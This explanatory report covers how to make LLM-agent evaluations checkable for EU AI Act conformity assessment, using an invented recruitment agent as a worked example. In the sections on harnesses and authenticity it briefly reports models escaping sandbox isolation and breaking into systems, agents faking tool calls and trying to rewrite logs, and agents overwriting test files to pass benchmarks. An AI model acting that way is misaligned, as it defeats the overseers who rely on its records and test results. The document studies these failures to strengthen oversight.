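# Verifiable evaluation of LLM agents as a condition for deployment under conformity assessment

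## The basics of LLM agents, evaluation and conformity assessment

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) plans and carries out several steps by calling tools that can change things outside it. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can send an email or alter a database record itself. Companies now sell agents for work that affects people's rights, such as hiring. For some of that work, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires the provider to show, before the sale, that the system meets a list of legal requirements. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements is called conformity assessment. Part of the evidence has to come from tests of the agent, and these tests are of little use to an assessor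 who cannot verify the results.

### The agent and its configuration

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026), the smallest addition that makes it an agent is a loop in which software gives the model a prompt, executes the action named in its output, feeds back the result and calls the model again. Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or scaffold. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components and exclude from it the model's weights and the outside systems on which the agent acts.

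A hypothetical software firm sells employers a recruitment agent. The agent reads the applications for a vacancy, ranks the applicants, writes the results into the employer's applicant database and emails the applicants. The example is invented, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists CV screening, ranking, interview scheduling and rejection emails as the usual actions of agents in human resources. The table lists the agent's parts under the eight headings of Gertler and colleagues, with the model added.

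| Part | In the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Model | One version of a commercial language model, which the firm rents from another company |
| Orchestration and planning | Read the vacancy, assess each application, rank, update the database, then send emails |
| Context and memory | The vacancy text, the CVs, notes from earlier runs |
| Tools | Read a CV, query and update the applicant database, send an email |
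| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions: the employer's hiring criteria, the tone of letters |
| Sandbox | Access to the applicant database and the mail server, and to nothing else on the employer's network |
| Permissions | Reading and ranking run automatically; a rejection email needs a recruiter's approval |
| Checks and records | A check that every ranked applicant exists; a log of every tool call |
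| Runtime | Retries after a failed database write; a time limit for each vacancy |

The database updates and the emails are the agent's external actions. The ranking changes nothing by itself, but it largely determines whom the employer invites. The sandbox and the permissions are separate safeguards, and one can fail while the other works. For example, an agent confined to the applicant database can still reject everyone in it if its permissions don't require a recruiter's approval.

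Together these parts make up the configuration, which is everything that fixes an agent's behaviour: the model version, prompts, tools, memory, permissions and the software that runs the model. Evaluations need to test the configuration because the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from software engineering. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 (a leading model of late 2025) scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the harness sold by its developer, Anthropic. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard harness.

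Other comparisons also suggest that the harness affects results, but they are weaker evidence. Gertler and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Mobile, where the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first harness and six in the second, and they add that the two results were not matched for computing power. Zhang and colleagues were also defending a thesis, and they chose cases that fit it. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), agreement between harnesses about which models are better ranged from 0.151 on a test of web browsing to 0.852 on a test of reproducing published research, where 1 would be full agreement. How much the harness matters therefore depends on the task. None of these figures comes from recruitment, and Gertler and colleagues concede that most of what is known about harnesses comes from coding agents.

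Customer service is somewhat closer to the example. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested agents on a simulated retail help desk. Changing only the strategy by which the agent reasons and calls tools lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400. That drop is a rough estimate, because each combination of model and strategy was tested on only 15 tasks. When a different model was completely rerun with its configuration unchanged, its score moved from 0.733 to 0.867, a shift half as large. The direction of the strategy's effect is easier to believe than its size, since all three models in the comparison did worst with the same strategy.

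The hardware an agent runs on is also part of its configuration. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model in one harness on the same tasks, varying only the available memory and processing power. Scores were 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the tightest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. Above roughly three times the recommended resources, the agent also began to solve tasks it had failed before, because it could install large software packages and run heavy test suites.

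The harness affects how much harm an agent does as well as how competent it is. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI later reported that the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the assignment can fall more than 100-fold when the same kind of test uses the harness and instructions of its commercial products. Gertler and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that it comes from OpenAI itself and applies only to that one evaluation. Still, nobody could have determined either level of risk from the model alone.

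People interpret a benchmark score as a measure of the model, of progress in the field, or of the agent. Zhang and colleagues hold that only the last interpretation is well defined. This limitation matters little for a deployment decision, because the employer will run the whole agent, including its harness.

### What an evaluation consists of

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the main terms of agent testing, which are now mostly standard. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. The agent attempts it in an environment, which for the recruitment agent would be a copy of the applicant database filled with invented people and a mail server that intercepts every outgoing message. One attempt is a run, or trial. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in that run. A grader is the program,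 person or model that decides whether the run succeeded. The score summarizes the graders' verdicts, most simply as the share of runs that passed. The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a single run is weak evidence of how reliably it performs the task.

Suppose the test database holds 40 applications for a nursing post, and 12 of the applicants lack the required licence. The task is to mark those 12 as ineligible, rank the other 28 and, with the recruiter's approval, email the 12. A short program can grade the marking and the emails by comparing the database before and after the task and counting the messages on the mail server. The ranking is harder to grade because no list of right answers exists for the order of 28 qualified nurses. The firm needs either human graders, who are slow and expensive, or a second language model with written criteria, which is cheap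 but gives verdicts that vary and need checking against human ones.

Any grader applies a rule that somebody wrote, and the rule can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

### Three senses of "verifiable"

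An evaluation is verifiable if someone can check its outcomes, record and result without trusting the party that ran it. This definition combines three properties, and an evaluation can have any one of them without the other two.

One is that the outcome can be checked. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes at the end of a run from the state in which it leaves the environment. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, if the recruitment agent reports that it has sent all 12 unlicensed applicants their email, but the mail server holds only nine, a grader that reads only the closing message would pass the run.

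The result must also be reproducible. Suppose the firm reports a 95% pass rate, and an employer who repeats the tests a month later gets 85%. The model's supplier has meanwhile changed it without changing its name, so neither side can now find out whether the 95% was ever right. Scores vary somewhat even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on a programming benchmark and found that scores from a single run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Reproducing a result can therefore only mean matching it within a stated margin, and a ten-point gap would need explaining.

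The remaining property is authenticity, meaning that the log can be shown to contain what really happened. For example, the recruitment agent's log might show a recruiter's approval before every rejection email, when in fact the emails went out first and a fault in the harness filled in the approvals afterwards. An auditor with only the log would find nothing wrong.

After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, an independent investigation found that agents under evaluation had circulated techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from those that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such passages, all small in scale. The investigators also saw attempts to rewrite earlier entries, but could not establish that any had succeeded. Gertler and colleagues, who report these findings, recommend storing logs where the agent cannot write. They add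 that safe storage does not prove that the log is complete or that the recorded actions match those the agent took. Checking this requires comparing the log with an independent source, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

Meeting one criterion does not make up for failing another. A faulty grader can give the same wrong score every time, and a log can be authentic even though the scores it records are wrong.

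### Conformity assessment and its origin in product law

The law on conformity assessment predates LLM agents. In the early 1980s, the European Community was trying to remove trade barriers by writing a separate, highly technical directive for each kind of product, and the work was slow. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) limited legislation to essential requirements, worded precisely enough to enforce. Standards bodies would work out the technical detail in voluntary standards. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the essential requirements. A producer who didn't follow the standards would have to prove conformity some other way.

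In 2008 the EU turned this approach into a common template for product laws, the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) explains that one of the framework's two founding acts supplies model provisions and assessment procedures for legislators to use in each sector's law, and the other governs accreditation, the public control of assessment bodies. The AI Act follows the same pattern. A producer works out which essential requirements apply and usually follows the harmonised standards, which are European standards that carry the presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited them. The producer then gathers the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. For the recruitment agent, the technical file would have to describe how the parts fit together, how the firm tested and validated the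 system, and which later changes it has planned. High-risk AI systems, the category with the heaviest duties, also go into an EU-wide database, according to a practitioner panel reported in ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act’s conformity assessments* (2025).

The product-safety model requires proof before a product is sold, whereas a court asks for it after someone has been harmed. A producer without proof cannot lawfully make the declaration, and without the declaration the product cannot carry the CE marking or be lawfully sold, however harmless it may be. In 1985 the Council of the European Communities stated that product laws need not systematically require third-party certification, and it accepted the manufacturer's own declaration as a means of proof. In exchange, authorities kept the right to make spot checks, to take a dangerous product off the market despite its paperwork,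 and to act against whoever had signed. Verifiability matters more when providers assess themselves, because the first outsider to look at the evidence may be an official who arrives years later.

The AI Act provides for both self-assessment and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the purpose. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, point out that both need verifiable evidence. They also distinguish testing from controls, such as documentation, quality management and clear responsibilities. A good evaluation of the recruitment agent would cover only part of the testing, because the assessment also covers the data and the model.

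### Agents under the AI Act

The AI Act contains no legal category called "agent". Nannini and colleagues think legislators left it out deliberately, so that the Act would cover AI systems of any architecture and its definitions would not need rewriting for each new design. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The recruitment agent easily fits this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also says that the existing definitions cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

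Whether an AI system needs a conformity assessment depends on its purpose. Most agents count as AI systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, stress that they are not necessarily high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm's agent will need an assessment once the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027. The company that supplies the underlying model has separate duties under another chapter and is not responsible for the agent the firm built on it. It is less clear whether the high-risk rules apply, and to whom, when an employer pastes a batch of CVs into a general chatbot. William Dunning, a lawyer on the panel that ICAEW reported, called this a big area of uncertainty.

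A deeper objection to treating agents as products is that agents can change after deployment. The New Legislative Framework concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act likewise assumes a system with clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable risk afterwards. That description fits a toaster better than an agent that accumulates notes on past applicants and whose model another company can update. Naming the exact configuration under test partly answers the objection, because it specifies which system the evidence is about.

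The firm tests a named configuration of the recruitment agent, keeps a record of the runs in a form that outsiders can check, and then uses that record to decide whether to release the agent. The firm also puts this evidence in the technical file, where the assessor, who may be the firm itself, checks it against the requirements of the Act.

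## Tests with outcomes that can be checked

Before anyone can run the nursing task described above as a test, the firm has to specify the state in which every run starts, the instruction, the actions the agent may take and the condition for success. It also has to list the side effects that fail a run even when the agent completes the task.

### One test for the recruitment agent

| Element | In the nursing test |
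|---|---|
| Initial state | A fresh copy of the applicant database, with 40 invented applications for the nursing post and 60 for two other vacancies; an empty test mail server; a clock set to 1 March. Twelve of the 40 nurses have no licence, or one that expires before the job starts on 1 April |
| Instruction | Mark applicants without a licence valid on 1 April as ineligible, rank the others by the attached criteria and, once the recruiter approves, email the ineligible ones |
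| Permitted actions | Read CVs; change the eligibility and rank fields for this vacancy; ask the recruiter for approval; send approved emails |
| Success condition | Exactly the 12 unlicensed applicants carry the mark "ineligible"; the other 28 hold ranks 1 to 28; the mail server holds one rejection for each of the 12, sent after approval |
| Forbidden side effects | Any change to other fields or other vacancies; any email to anyone else; any attempt to send a rejection before approval |

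The test needs the 60 other applications because a grader can only detect damage to records that exist. A script plays the recruiter and approves every request. A script that refused mistaken rejections would be more realistic, but the grader would then miss the agent's mistakes. A separate test must check whether the agent obeys a refusal.

A faulty setup can invalidate a test result before the agent does anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and recommends clearing all data left over from earlier runs, keeping the answers where the agent cannot reach them and freezing the environment. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. In the nursing test, the clock must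 also be frozen, because an agent that sees the real date might treat 1 April as already past.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest writing an automatic solver, a script that carries out the task using the known answers. If the solver fails, the test is probably impossible. Deliberately bad agents are just as easy to write. An agent that does nothing should fail the nursing test, and it does, because it leaves 12 records unmarked. An agent that rejects everyone also fails, because it emails 28 people it shouldn't.

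### What each grader can decide

Comparing the database before and after the run is enough to grade most of the nursing test. *τ-Bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service in retail and air travel, similarly compares the database at the end of a conversation with a goal state written by its designers. The comparison shows whether the right records changed and, if it covers the whole database, whether anything else did. It usually can't show the order in which things happened. It also errs when the goal state is wrong or is only one of several correct results. For example, if a nurse's licence expires on 20 March and the CV mentions a pending renewal, the agent could defensibly mark the nurse ineligible or ask the recruiter first, but the goal state allows only one of these.

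Graders of this kind have done well in at least one comparison. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether the agent had really failed in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all the runs on which the models disagreed. The recorded verdict was wrong in 15.3% of cases, either because the grader had rejected a correct solution or because nobody could have completed the task.

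| Benchmark | What the grader inspects | Failures audited | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0% |
| VisualWebArena | Answers, web addresses, page state, images | 23 | 13.0% |
| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer and its applications | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses, page state | 23 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | Answer text, against a reference answer | 23 | 21.7% |

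The wrong verdicts on AssistantBench all came from tasks broken by problems such as dead search engines, while those on WebArena all came from the grader. The audit found no errors in 24 WorkArena runs. This is encouraging for the recruitment agent, which also works on business records, but the true error rate could still be above 10%. The audit covered only runs graded as failures, so it doesn't estimate how often a grader passes a run that should have failed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to release an agent.

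Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They suit agents that write software, but in the recruitment agent they suit only components, such as the code that reads expiry dates. They miss faults that the chosen inputs don't trigger. Zhu and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in which agents passed the tests without a correct fix on 5.2% of tasks. In their own work, they found that KernelBench varied the numbers it fed to a program but never their arrangement in memory, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

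A trajectory rule checks the agent's steps instead of the result. Only such a rule can establish that the recruiter gave approval before the rejection emails were sent, provided the log is authentic. These rules typically err by rejecting a legitimate route. For example, *WebArena Verified*, an audited version of the WebArena browsing benchmark, has a rule that checks for a specific request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that calls websites through their programming interfaces, so the rule did not fit, and the researchers converted the affected tasks to checks of the answer. The recruitment firm should therefore write a trajectory rule only where the order or the route is itself a requirement, which is true of getting approval before sending but not of reading the CVs in order of arrival.

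Human raters can recognise correct results that an automatic grader's rules do not cover. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed runs that an automatic grader had marked as failed. The agent was built on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and was tested on 165 browsing tasks in four settings. The reviewers gave most weight to the state of the environment, then to screenshots, the results of each action and the final answer. They gave least weight to the agent's own notes, which could not override the other evidence. The successes they found added between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points to the agent's success rate.

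The missed successes also distorted a comparison. When the agent without written guidance got 25 steps per task instead of 15, its automatic score fell from 49 tasks to 43, which suggested that the extra steps hurt its performance. After human review, the scores were 58 with 15 steps and 57 with 25. Human review has weaknesses besides its cost. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise scores, and only some of the runs had two independent reviewers.

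Ranking the 28 licensed nurses requires judgment, which at scale usually means using a model as the judge. Dong and colleagues used model judges from two companies, and the judges disagreed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 runs. Gan and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges favour answers in certain positions and text generated by their own model. The firm can test for position bias by showing its judge the same two nurses in both orders.

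A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the run it is shown. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* by Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), seven models judged the same runs in full and in shortened form. When a single summary action replaced several steps, 31.0% of the verdicts that had been correct on the full record were lost, because the models gave either a wrong verdict or none. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts across all the kinds of shortening tested.

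An LLM judge may add little where a fixed check is possible. *TimeWarp* (2026), another browsing benchmark, has fixed checks for 229 of its 231 goals, and on a collection of runs their verdicts matched those of a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time. This agreement does not prove that either is right, but the fixed checks cost almost nothing and always return the same verdict for the same run.

### Task validity and outcome validity

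Zhu and colleagues group the faults of agent tests by which of two conditions they violate. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. An impossible task violates task validity, and so does a task that an agent can complete by a shortcut. A grader that rejects a correct answer violates outcome validity. Their checklist also covers reporting, such as whether a benchmark's developers disclose known flaws and report statistical uncertainty.

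Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks showed that seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

Their best-known finding concerns τ-bench. In some of its airline tasks, the customer makes a request that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the task counts as passed if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes these tasks too. They make up 38% of the airline tasks, so this agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In the retail tasks the share was only 6%. Zhu and colleagues present the flaw as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under their outcome checks in another, which suggests that the two conditions are hard to separate in practice.

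The recruitment firm could easily repeat this mistake when testing whether the agent refuses an instruction to reject every applicant over 50. If the grader checks only that nobody received a rejection, an agent that crashed on startup passes. The test should also require a reply that declines the instruction, and the firm should report refusal tests separately from tests that require the agent to complete a task.

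Other faults came from graders that checked for a sign of success rather than success itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked for the pause command in the database's log, so agents could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, whether or not the database executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5%. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. (A later section covers agents that do this deliberately.) Other errors lowered scores. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which reduced one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

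Several of these benchmarks have since been repaired. Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench themselves. For τ-bench, *SABER* (2025) re-audited the airline and retail tasks and found contradictory booking policies, as well as instructions to "pay with the credit card" for customers who had several. The *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks on Princeton's HAL leaderboard keeps only 26 of the original 50 and drops the rest for faults such as wrong answer keys. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, included corrections from outside audits in its successor, *𝜏³-Bench*, and added a set of banking tasks. *SENTINEL* (2026) soon found faults in the banking tasks. It replayed 2,572 failed runs against the expected results and identified tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the expected result depended on something the instructions left open or contradicted.

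OSWorld has a similar history. Its developers spent more than 400 hours on checks before the first release in 2024. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), users still reported about 300 problems, which took roughly ten people two months to fix. The 17.5% of verdicts that Dong and colleagues found to be wrong a year later came from runs on this repaired version. WebArena Verified audited all 812 WebArena tasks and replaced the loose text matching, which reduced wrongly failed runs by about 11% for the one agent tested.

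Zhu and colleagues also assessed BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected 48 of 100 randomly sampled BIRD examples. A firm that writes its own tests has fewer users to find mistakes than any of these projects, so it should expect similar error rates and set aside time to look for errors. If it cites a public benchmark in its technical file, it needs to state which version it used.

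### How errors compound

These faults can occur together in one evaluation. In August 2026, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposed a simple model of the combined effect:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Here V is the share of valid signal left in the final score. V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ is how faithfully simulated users and environments match real ones during the run, and V₃ is the validity of the judgment. If the tasks lose 30% of the signal, the simulation 20% and the judge 25%, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. A perfect judge would raise that limit only to 56%, so better grading can't make up for badly chosen tasks.

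For V₁, Caban relies on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist's findings. For V₂, research on τ-bench's retail tasks found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. That matters for the recruitment agent if a language model writes the test applicants' CVs and messages.

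Caban presents the formula as a heuristic bound, not a theorem. It assumes that the three losses are independent, but shared biases can make the true figure worse if the same company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the runs. The 42% is an invented example. No published benchmark in the analysis has a value for V₃, mostly because a single fixed rule scores the runs and there is no second rater to compare it with. A person can serve as the second rater, as the human review of WebArena-Lite shows. The formula also doesn't account for wrongly failed runs offsetting wrongly passed ones, which can leave an average score about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

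Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The papers were chosen by hand to cover known problems, so the survey doesn't show how common the omission is in the field. For scores used to decide deployment or legal compliance, Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. To apply this to the nursing test, the firm would have the model judge and several recruiters assess the same rankings, then calculate alpha from their assessments.

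### Deriving tests from legal rules

In the tests described so far, the author decided what to test, but tests for an agent in a regulated field can start from the law. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a method that begins with an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. For each rule, a language model writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule correctly and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, the model adds cases just above and just below it. For example, American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so the test set would include transactions slightly above and below that amount. The method then adds scenarios for the industry's business metrics, adds attacks on each action the agent may take, and removes duplicates.

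For the nursing post, a test of the rule that nurses need a valid licence on their first day would include one applicant with a valid licence, one with an expired licence, and two whose licences run out on 31 March and 1 April. Bans on discrimination contain no threshold, so someone has to decide what would count as a violation. One option is to test with two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

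Tuan and Sanyal measure the result as regulatory coverage, the share of legal requirements that at least one scenario tests. Their pilot, published in June 2026, covered five combinations of industry and country, drawn from financial services, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. For each combination, they listed 25 requirements from the legal texts and prepared five faulty versions of an agent, for a total of 125 requirements and 25 faulty versions. They compared four ways of generating scenarios, which produced 1,800 in total.

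| What the generating model received | Regulatory coverage | Faults caught when the scenarios ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Invented user personas and scenario types | 33.1% | 53% |
| Extracts from the ontology as plain text | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48.3% | 40% |

The difference in the main comparison, 48.3% against 33.1%, is statistically significant, and it remained when two other models generated the scenarios. But the persona method was the weakest of the four and did worse than giving the model almost no information. The ontology's leads over the plain prompt and the text extracts were not significant after the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run several comparisons. The pilot therefore doesn't establish that the structure of an ontology adds anything to the text of the rules.

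It also doesn't show that better coverage finds more faults. The ontology's scenarios caught the fewest faults when they ran, although with only 25 faults the differences may be due to chance. Even the best method left more than half the requirements untested, possibly in part because each test set had 30 scenarios, too few to include both a correct case and a violation for each of 25 requirements.

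The grading adds further doubt because Claude Sonnet 4 both generated the scenarios in the main experiment and judged which requirements they covered. One author also designed the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and founded the company that sells the platform. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all of this and report the unfavourable results in full. Their framework then turns pass rates into a deployment verdict, but the pilot did not test that step. The safer lesson for the recruitment firm is to keep a list of the applicable rules, have a lawyer check it, and record which tests cover each rule.

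### Verifiers that produce evidence

A model judge that gives one run 0.52 and another 0.49 leaves an assessor with nothing to check. When Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, ran an existing scoring judge on 180 runs, 139 of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Their own system, released in November 2026, returns a certificate that lists what it checked, how, and what it found. It works in five steps:

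1. A model breaks the run down into separate claims before any check takes place. The system ties each claim about a past action to the recorded tool call.
2. Another model turns the task into a list of acceptance conditions. It sees the instruction and basic data about the initial state, but nothing the agent did or wrote, so the agent can't narrow the goal to what it happened to achieve.
3. A critic looks for a case that would meet every condition and still be a failure, and for a correct solution that would break one of them.
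4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, a second runs it on the files and programs the agent left behind, and a third reviews the evidence.
5. An ordinary program computes the verdict. A check that crashes never counts in the agent's favour, and the agent's log alone cannot verify the final result.

In the nursing test, the second step would produce conditions such as "every applicant who received a rejection lacks a licence valid on 1 April". An assessor could rerun that check without trusting the model that proposed it.

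Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with five recorded runs each. On 36 tasks, some runs had passed and others had failed. The system ranked a passing run first on 30 of these, compared with 24 for the scoring judge using the same underlying model and about 28 for the judge in its best published configuration. The comparison slightly favours the new system, because a tie for first place counts as a success if any tied run passed, and a five-level verdict scale probably produces more ties than a numerical score.

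The certificate was most useful in a case where the benchmark itself was wrong. One task required a fast program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. A submitted program got full marks, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and kept one on which the program's answer was wrong, so anyone can rerun that example and see the failure. The benchmark's correctness tests had reused one matrix for each size, and its speed tests did not check the answers.

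The system also makes mistakes. On two of the tasks it missed, it approved a failed run because it had checked the result against data the agent had produced. In recruitment, this would mean checking the rejection emails against the agent's own eligibility marks instead of the licence dates in the CVs. On two others, it rejected the only correct run because it read an instruction too literally. A stronger model corrected some other kinds of error but repeated these two. Certification also takes tens of minutes per run, while the scoring judge takes seconds.

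A certificate for the ranking of the 28 licensed nurses could show that the agent counted each applicant's years of experience correctly and applied the weights in the employer's criteria. Recruiters would still have to judge whether those weights produce a good shortlist, and they may disagree.

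## How many runs a pass requires

The recruitment agent may pass the nursing test on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same configuration and a faultless grader. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, usually picking each one at random from a set of likely continuations. An agent makes thousands of these choices in a run, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next, so a single run shows only one of the many ways the agent might behave.

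### Variation between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running 12 configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The configurations combined three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. One configuration averaged 31.4%, but its single runs scored from 28.8% to 32.4%.

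Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as before, although a model at that setting always takes the most likely token and in theory should produce identical runs. The variation came from small numerical differences in how servers process requests. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were the same, but then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The single-file run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

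This variation makes small improvements hard to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of two percentage points, and about 36 runs for a gain of one point.

An average over 500 tasks also hides how much the result of a single task can vary from run to run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program on a million flights the agents had not seen, measuring the chance that it ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages. When they compared two pairings that shared a model, using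 three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Three runs were enough to reliably get a better program by keeping the best one, provided that someone first removed any that broke the task's data rules. Only ten of the 312 runs broke them, but those ten included the seven highest scores. The recruitment firm could likewise generate three rankings and keep the best, but this wouldn't work for rejection emails, which can't be taken back once sent.

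### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Three measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, then for eight attempts:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 100%

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

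Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard failed attempts. An employer who uses the recruitment agent for eight similar vacancies needs it to succeed on all eight, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

The 43% assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. The average is still 90%, but pass^8 is now 90% too. The average alone therefore can't determine pass^k, and the firm has to run each task several times. If a task succeeds in c of m runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate its two measures as follows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

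pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Each metric is then averaged over the tasks. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, scored 34.4% on pass@1, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been 0.5%. The agent evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

### Four dimensions of reliability

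*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions, which it measures with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | A test of the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether reruns give the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Does the same nurse get the same decision twice? |
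| Robustness | How much success falls after tool faults, format changes or reworded instructions | Does the agent cope if the database returns its columns in a new order? |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Is it less confident about licences it misreads? |
| Safety | How often the agent violates a constraint, and how severe the violations are | Does it email anyone without approval? |

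The formula for the consistency of outcomes is:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which task t succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the measure only makes sense alongside the success rate. It also somewhat overstates consistency when runs are few. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, but its score would approach 0 over many. An early preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, which the conference version corrects.

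Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions but keep safety separate. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average score.

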